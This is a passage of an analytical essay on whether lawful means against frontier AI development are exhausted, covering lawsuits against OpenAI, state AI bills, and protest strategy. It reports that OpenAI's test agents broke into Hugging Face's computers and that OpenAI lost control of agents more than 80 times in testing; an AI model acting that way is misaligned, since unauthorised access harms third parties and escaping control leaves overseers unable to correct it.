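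OpenAI could object that briefing people about AI accidents is LASST's normal work. In the 2023 case that allowed this kind of standing, a doctors' association had diverted at least 200 hours from its other work.

A new law helps LASST because, since January 2026, defendants in California can't escape liability by arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. But the computer crime law requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly", and the new law doesn't obviously remove that requirement. LASST's best evidence is the sequence of events it alleges. It says OpenAI took a compromised software tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. That suggests OpenAI knew the agents were misbehaving, though perhaps not that they would break into another company.

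LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to access other people's computers without permission, either directly or through its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the court does not appear to have ruled. Even a complete victory for LASST would not restrict which models OpenAI could train. But OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it knowingly let its agents access computers without permission again, which might make it much more careful about testing them.

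California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the same breach on 16 November and has a much better chance. A state doesn't have to prove that it lost money. California judges also presume that the public interest favours an injunction if the state will probably win and the law it is enforcing provides for one.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of public nuisance and unfair competition. He writes that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has obstructed his investigation. According to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. No ruling has been reported.

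Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from risky practices. He doesn't want to end frontier development, and he praises AI's potential to speed up scientific discovery if companies build it safely.

California's earlier public nuisance case against lead paint makers shows that such a suit can be powerful but slow. Local governments sued in 2000, won a judgment of more than $1 billion in 2014, had it partly upheld in 2017 and settled for $305 million in 2019. A preliminary injunction could give an AI case an effect much sooner, but without one, Bonta's suit may be of little use to people who expect a catastrophe within three years.

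### Musk's defeat and OpenAI's restructuring

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction against the company's restructuring but offered an early trial. The court dismissed his claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late. By mid-June, Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) had reported both the dismissal and a new suit by Florida.

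Musk's defeat in his lawsuit against OpenAI is poor evidence that courts won't restrain AI companies, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and Musk wasn't asking for an end to frontier AI, which his own company also builds. Time limits on suing are also less of a problem for plaintiffs who challenge something a company is still doing.

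State officials achieved more without a trial. OpenAI had planned to end its non-profit board's control of the business. In April 2025, former employees and other critics asked the attorneys general of California, where the company is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to intervene. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May after talking to both offices. In October the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring with conditions:

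- The non-profit appoints the board of the new for-profit company.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not profits for shareholders.
- A safety committee of the non-profit can order precautions, up to stopping the release of a model.

Lawful pressure therefore produced a committee that can halt a release, a power Governor Newsom had refused to give the courts a year earlier. But OpenAI's non-profit chooses the committee's members, and the power to halt a release does little about dangers that arise before then. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models in a test.

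### Pending cases and the last-resort condition

Lawful channels are not exhausted in the strict sense while even one suit is pending. The pending suit also matters if exhaustion requires only a good-faith attempt. When protesters blocked Anthropic's doors on 19 November, the suit asking for most of what they wanted had been filed only seven days earlier. They could reasonably predict that it would fail, but the courts had not yet rejected it.

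The same criticism would be unfair to the people who blockaded OpenAI in February 2025. Nobody had yet asked a court for a freeze, and the best evidence in the current cases comes from hacks more than a year later. A lawsuit then would probably have closely resembled the one against the collider.

On the reasonable-alternative reading, filing a suit does not by itself show whether lawful channels have been exhausted. If a judge is very likely to dismiss the non-profits' case, the case is not a good reason for protesters to refrain from a blockade, though they would still need reason to think a blockade is more likely to work.

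The suit will also continue whether or not anyone blocks a door. Most people who want to help can give only money, but an AI researcher could provide expert evidence, and an employee could testify about what happens inside a lab. If the case survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs could question executives under oath.

The answer also depends on what advocates want. For those who want independent checks on OpenAI, two attorneys general are already in court asking for safeguards and have a decent chance of getting some. The one lawsuit seeking a freeze is very ambitious, and its prospects should be clearer once a judge decides whether it can proceed.

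## How should partial wins and defeats be counted?

People on both sides of this dispute know roughly the same record of bills, vetoes, summits and lawsuits but draw opposite conclusions from it. Much of the disagreement is about how to count partial wins and defeats. For example, a vetoed safety bill that comes back in a weaker form can look like progress, or like proof that politicians will never do enough.

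### Those who say lawful means have failed

In October 2024 a Stop AI organiser defended a planned blockade in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, writing that OpenAI and the US government "disregard the will of the people". The organiser cited the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll on preventing superintelligence as evidence. In a separate document, Stop AI says 76% of respondents thought keeping AI from quickly reaching superhuman abilities should be an important goal of AI policy.

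The organiser then weakened the argument by calling a poll answer "low-commitment" and guessing that most Americans don't feel strongly yet. If so, politicians who do nothing are right to expect that few voters will punish them, and they are not really defying the public. The organiser hoped that a blockade would change this by showing worried people that they can act, but marches and advertisements do that too. The argument supports breaking the law only if arrests win more support than lawful publicity would for the same effort.

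Reichstadter gave the most explicit defence at OpenAI's door in February 2025, when he claimed a "right of necessity", which in law belongs only to people with no adequate lawful alternative. Kirchner told the same crowd that they would try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) and invited them to join an "act of civil disobedience". In the remarks that KQED quoted, neither named a lawful option and explained why it would fail. They argued that the danger was terrible and close, which is a reason to act but doesn't show that chaining a door works better than lobbying.

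Krueger is harder to classify. He has spoken alongside people who break the law, at Stop AI's press conference and at the November rally, and he shares their impatience. But in *AI is not inevitable*, the post that introduced his organisation, Evitable, he called the barriers "political, not technical" and set out to inform and organise the public. In March 2026 he wanted to form a "broad anti-AI coalition", according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. He presumably started Evitable because he thinks the public can still change something. His complaint is therefore better evidence that lawful campaigns have been too weak than that they can't work.

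PauseAI rejects civil disobedience most directly. It holds that a pause is "entirely achievable" by democratic means, and if that is true, civil disobedience is not a last resort. This is a forecast, so enough failed bills and summits could refute it. Elmore's phrase "democratic change through democratic means" sounds more like a principle that campaigners shouldn't force a policy on a public that hasn't chosen it, even if persuasion fails. Those failures would not change the mind of someone who holds this principle.

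### Those who say campaigners have hardly tried

Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, concluded in 2025 that most AI safety advocacy had been "insider-focused" and "disconnected from broader public energy", as Transformer reported. This was deliberate for years, and in spring 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traced it to a fear that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the dangers of superintelligence helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But it meant that campaigners did little to reach the voters they would later need. In a 2024 survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, insularity was among the main complaints about the field's big mistakes.

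Waging Nonviolence (2025), a publication about protest movements, reached a similar conclusion that June. It listed what successful movements have, including well-known leaders and a story that connects scattered grievances, and found that AI safety still had no equivalent of Greta Thunberg.

The best evidence of neglected opportunities comes from Britain. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. Its methods were simple. It bought advertisements to reach the public and sent cold emails to politicians. Alfour works on the campaign and has a strong incentive to promote it, and a politician's support is not a law. Still, the House of Commons alone has 650 members, and if cold emails could win over 112 lawmakers,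 it is unlikely that the rest had all heard the case and refused.

Consumer boycotts are another lawful tactic that campaigners have barely developed. About three dozen people protested outside OpenAI in March 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon, and many of them told Platformer that they had recently stopped using ChatGPT. One had moved to Google's Gemini, and several others were already loyal to Anthropic's Claude. Switching pressures one company by giving its rivals more business, so it may improve a contract but won't slow the AI race.

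The argument that activists have underused lawful channels was much stronger against the people who blockaded OpenAI in early 2025 than against those who blocked Anthropic's doors in November 2026. By then, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* had described activists training as lobbyists and following up repeatedly with their representatives. *You should come to The AI Protest* describes a July march in San Francisco as "fully legal and nonviolent", with a police escort. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner organisations for the October rallies, including a nurses' union, the Women's March and Krueger's Evitable. The movement does organise, but most of this work is too recent for anyone to say it has failed.

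More organising would also have drawbacks. Anton Leicht, a commentator who opposes building a popular movement, told Transformer that such a movement would probably drop extinction risk in favour of causes that draw crowds, such as data centres and child safety. That prediction has some basis, since extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic. Leicht also worries that the movement would lose credibility with experts. Campaigners might therefore have had a good reason to stay out of mass politics, and an unused channel wouldn't necessarily get them what they want.

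Organising also takes time, and Krueger believes people have less than five years to change course, according to the podcast For Humanity. That deadline makes slow options less reasonable, but rarely worthless. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing and taking effect in four years, and there is an even chance that disaster happens first. The bill then has a 5% chance of helping, which may still be better than anything else available. A short deadline also weakens the case for any blockade meant to persuade the public, who must then persuade the same slow legislature. It favours blockades over bills only if the blockade itself stops the dangerous work.

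### Is a weakened law a win?

Some campaigners think SB 1047 shows that compromise is useless. The bill was moderate, its supporters made further concessions in August 2024, most of the industry opposed it anyway, and the governor vetoed it. On this view, the companies would never have accepted anything that mattered, and SB 53 passed a year later because it required so little.

Raemon made a related complaint the day before the blockade in a LessWrong post, *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (2026). Raemon wrote that Anthropic was steering politicians towards "milquetoast regulations" that would come nowhere near making the world safe. If that is right, each weak law the company supports is part of the problem.

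A weak law can reduce the danger a little, and it can also change the chances of a stronger one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ban on dangerous research would cut the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, and an audit law by half a point. Without the audit law, the ban has a 10% chance of passing, so the expected reduction is 0.8 points. If campaigners win the audit law, they get half a point for certain, plus the other 7.5 points if the ban also passes. Winning the audit law therefore leaves them better off unless it makes people feel so safe that the ban's chance of passing falls below 4%.

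If the ban only ever had a 2% chance of passing, the expected reduction without the audit law is 0.16 points, so the audit law is worth having even if it removes that chance. This is a problem for anyone who says both that legislators will never pass a ban and that weak laws are a trap, because a weak law can't do much harm by blocking a ban that was hopeless. The two claims are consistent only if a ban could come some other way, such as through a mass movement that would disband once a weak law passed.

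The evidence from the states is mixed. SB 53 did not prevent Illinois from adding audits, but no state has revived the powers that would have let outsiders stop a company. Legislators seem willing to add more disclosure and checking to existing disclosure rules. No one knows whether they will ever go further and create a power to stop development, which is what the protesters care about most.

A weakened law is a win for people who wanted disclosure but at most a step for people who wanted a ban. It doesn't show that the channel can produce a ban, but it is also poor evidence that the channel can't, because SB 1047 didn't propose one.

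### Which demand should the test use?

Stop AI wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model since GPT-4. If the last-resort condition applies to that demand, lawful means look hopeless immediately. The condition would then perversely let groups with more extreme demands break the law sooner, and anybody could justify a blockade by asking for something no legislature would consider.

Critics can make the opposite mistake. Somebody will nearly always grant some small request, and a critic can then claim that lawful means are working. For example, if Anthropic adopted the product warning label Callender sought through his hunger strike, he would have won by his own rules, but the danger would be almost the same.

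It makes more sense to apply the test to the aim behind the protesters' demand, which is to reduce the danger. A smaller demand then counts as an alternative to the extent that it would also reduce the danger. With the invented numbers above, an audit law with a 40% chance of passing would reduce risk by an expected 0.2 points, compared with 0.16 points for a ban with a 2% chance, so a campaigner who ignores the audit law because it isn't a ban gives up the better option.

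People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will object that this assumes risk can be reduced bit by bit. If any company that builds superintelligence with current methods will lose control of it, then audits that make companies somewhat more careful save nobody unless they make a halt more likely later. Raemon, whose post says Anthropic's strategy could conceivably work but is far too risky, seems to hold a milder version of this view. Others think there are many dangers short of extinction and that careful companies catch some of them. This disagreement is about the nature of the danger, so evidence about legislatures won't settle it.

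Some intermediate demands might satisfy both camps. The July marchers asked every major lab to promise a pause if all the others promised too, and Sloan, in *Stop AI march*, stressed that this was not a call to outlaw language models. He also quoted a post from Anthropic's institute saying that it would be good to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A ban on RSI would also leave existing products alone, and four non-profits are already asking a court for something very close to it. Protesters who want an RSI ban therefore still have a lawful alternative, though perhaps a bad one, while those who want every large model destroyed have almost none. The second group has fewer lawful options because of what it demands, and this gives it no better excuse for blocking a door.

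### Whose efforts count?

If the purpose of trying lawful means is to learn whether they work, people can learn from other people's attempts. A retired teacher who sits down in protest outside OpenAI's office may never have met a legislator. Requiring her to repeat every meeting PauseAI has already had would be silly, since a senator who has refused ten lobbyists will probably refuse an eleventh.

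But protesters who count the movement's defeats as their own have to count its victories too. Someone who cites the veto of SB 1047 as a failure of "our" lobbying can't then dismiss the Illinois audit law as something other people wanted. And if they count the movement's three years of lobbying Congress as their own effort, that effort is unfinished, because the lobbyists will return when the new Congress meets in January.

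It is hard to decide which groups count as one movement. The Sunrise Movement helped to organise the occupation of OpenAI's lobbying office in August, then was a partner in the lawful rallies in October. Public Citizen, another partner in the rallies, is suing the companies. Treating all of these groups as one movement does little to help a protester argue that lawful channels are exhausted, because that movement has many more unused options than Stop AI does, as well as many more defeats.

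The individual still matters in one respect, because some people have lawful options that others lack. Raemon argued that Anthropic's employees would need a very strong reason to keep doing their ordinary jobs when they could use their time and reputation to persuade the company's leaders, or ask politicians for laws that would stop the company. An outsider can't do the first. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic brought the danger television coverage, was among the protesters outside its headquarters in November, KQED reported. Someone with Coxon's access to journalists and lawmakers would need a better reason to block a door than a student whose emails nobody answers.

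Counting the whole movement also gives its other members some claim to be consulted. Suppose 20 groups each consider a blockade that would in fact harm the lobbying, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. There is an 88% chance that at least one goes ahead (1 − 0.9²⁰). Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic group, which is also the most likely to be wrong, decides for everyone. Stop AI's founders knew that PauseAI's leaders considered law-breaking a mistake, because Elmore expelled them over it. They should have treated that disagreement as evidence, though not proof, that they were wrong, especially as PauseAI's members have to face the consequences when they next visit a legislator's office.

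But if every group had to wait for general agreement, the most cautious would always win, and movements can be too cautious. Pho observed in December 2026 that AI safety, a movement about the apocalypse, has a gap between its urgency and its openness to drastic measures. It is fair to require a group to consult others, but not to give each of them a veto.

### How is a closed channel different from a fair defeat?

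A channel is illusory if it offers people a hearing that can't affect the result. Losers can mistake an ordinary defeat for this, but several questions help to tell the two apart. Did the people who decided hear the case? Did they give reasons that responded to it? Would the result have changed if more people had been persuaded? Can the losers try again on the same terms?

SB 1047 looks like a fair defeat on most of these questions. Legislators heard the case and agreed with it, the governor gave reasons for his veto, and the sponsor returned with another bill. The third question is harder, because supporters had already persuaded large majorities in both chambers and the bill still failed. But voters gave the veto power to an official they elected, and supporters needed only six more Assembly votes to have enough for an override.

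The Hawley-Blumenthal bill on federal testing has not become law. When a committee never takes up a bill, its supporters get no vote and no explanation they can respond to. That is closer to exclusion than a veto is, but it also happens to most bills in Congress, including many that no industry opposes.

When bold bills usually fail anyway, a defeat is only weak evidence that a channel is closed, but a victory is strong evidence that it is open. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bold safety bill fails 80% of the time in a legislature that listens and 99% of the time in one that the industry controls, and that a campaigner starts out 30% sure that the industry is in control. Three defeats should raise this to about 45%. A single victory should then cut it to about 4%, because a legislature controlled by the industry would almost never pass such a bill.

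But a victory counts for less if it costs the industry little, since even a captured legislature might pass such a bill. Illinois's near-unanimous vote for audits shows that its legislature is open to audits, but it is much weaker evidence of how the legislature would treat a ban that could cost the companies billions.

### Does industry money close it?

*Student Activists Arrested After 'Occupying' Entrance to DC Office for AI Lobbyists* (LaChance, 2026) quotes one of the students who occupied the entrance to OpenAI's lobbying office, who spoke of acting "as the scales slide between the people and the billionaires". The midterm results count against the crude version of this view, that companies buy elections. When Platformer wrote about the anti-AI protests in March, committees friendly to the industry had raised almost $200 million, more than twice as much as those that wanted regulation.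 By the general election, the committees for regulation were spending more, and the industry's main committee lost most of its competitive races. Anyone who concluded in March that money had closed the electoral channel gave up too early.

In a better version of the argument, the companies can get their way without winning elections, because they only need to worry a few people at the last stage, after the public has stopped watching. A company can tell a governor that it may leave the state, and can keep lawyers in the room while officials rewrite a bill. A large political fund can work without being spent, because legislators who know about it may never propose a strong bill. On this account, the companies use money to block the rules that would stop them and let through any they can live with, so the campaigners' wins never include anything that matters. The states' record fits this well,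 since two governors removed the ban on risky releases after legislators had voted for it. Rich allies don't help much either, because the richest of them is Anthropic, which sells frontier AI.

This is the most convincing argument that some lawful channels are illusory, but a governor who honestly believed that release bans would drive useful companies away, and that disclosure was harmless, would have made the same decisions. To know which explanation is right, we would need to know whether officials changed their minds because of arguments or because of threats and donations, and the governors' published explanations can't show that. The filter also didn't stop voters from rejecting data centres in nearly every local measure, which could cost the industry far more than an audit would.

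Even if the argument is right, it does little to justify blocking doors. Companies that can afford lobbyists can also afford security guards and lawyers, and a blockade meant to change the law would still have to win over the same governors. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First accepts the premise about money, telling Transformer that persuasion alone will never match the industry's dollars and political influence. He concluded that AI safety campaigners need allies with power of their own, such as people angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. Customers, workers, investors and voters, who Transformer says have the most leverage over large companies, can all use that leverage lawfully.

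A protester can still answer that such a coalition would win rules about jobs and electricity but none about extinction, as Leicht fears. Money would then have closed the channel mainly to people worried about losing control of AI. They would have a real complaint, but partly against their own allies, and a blockade outside Anthropic would not obviously help persuade those allies.
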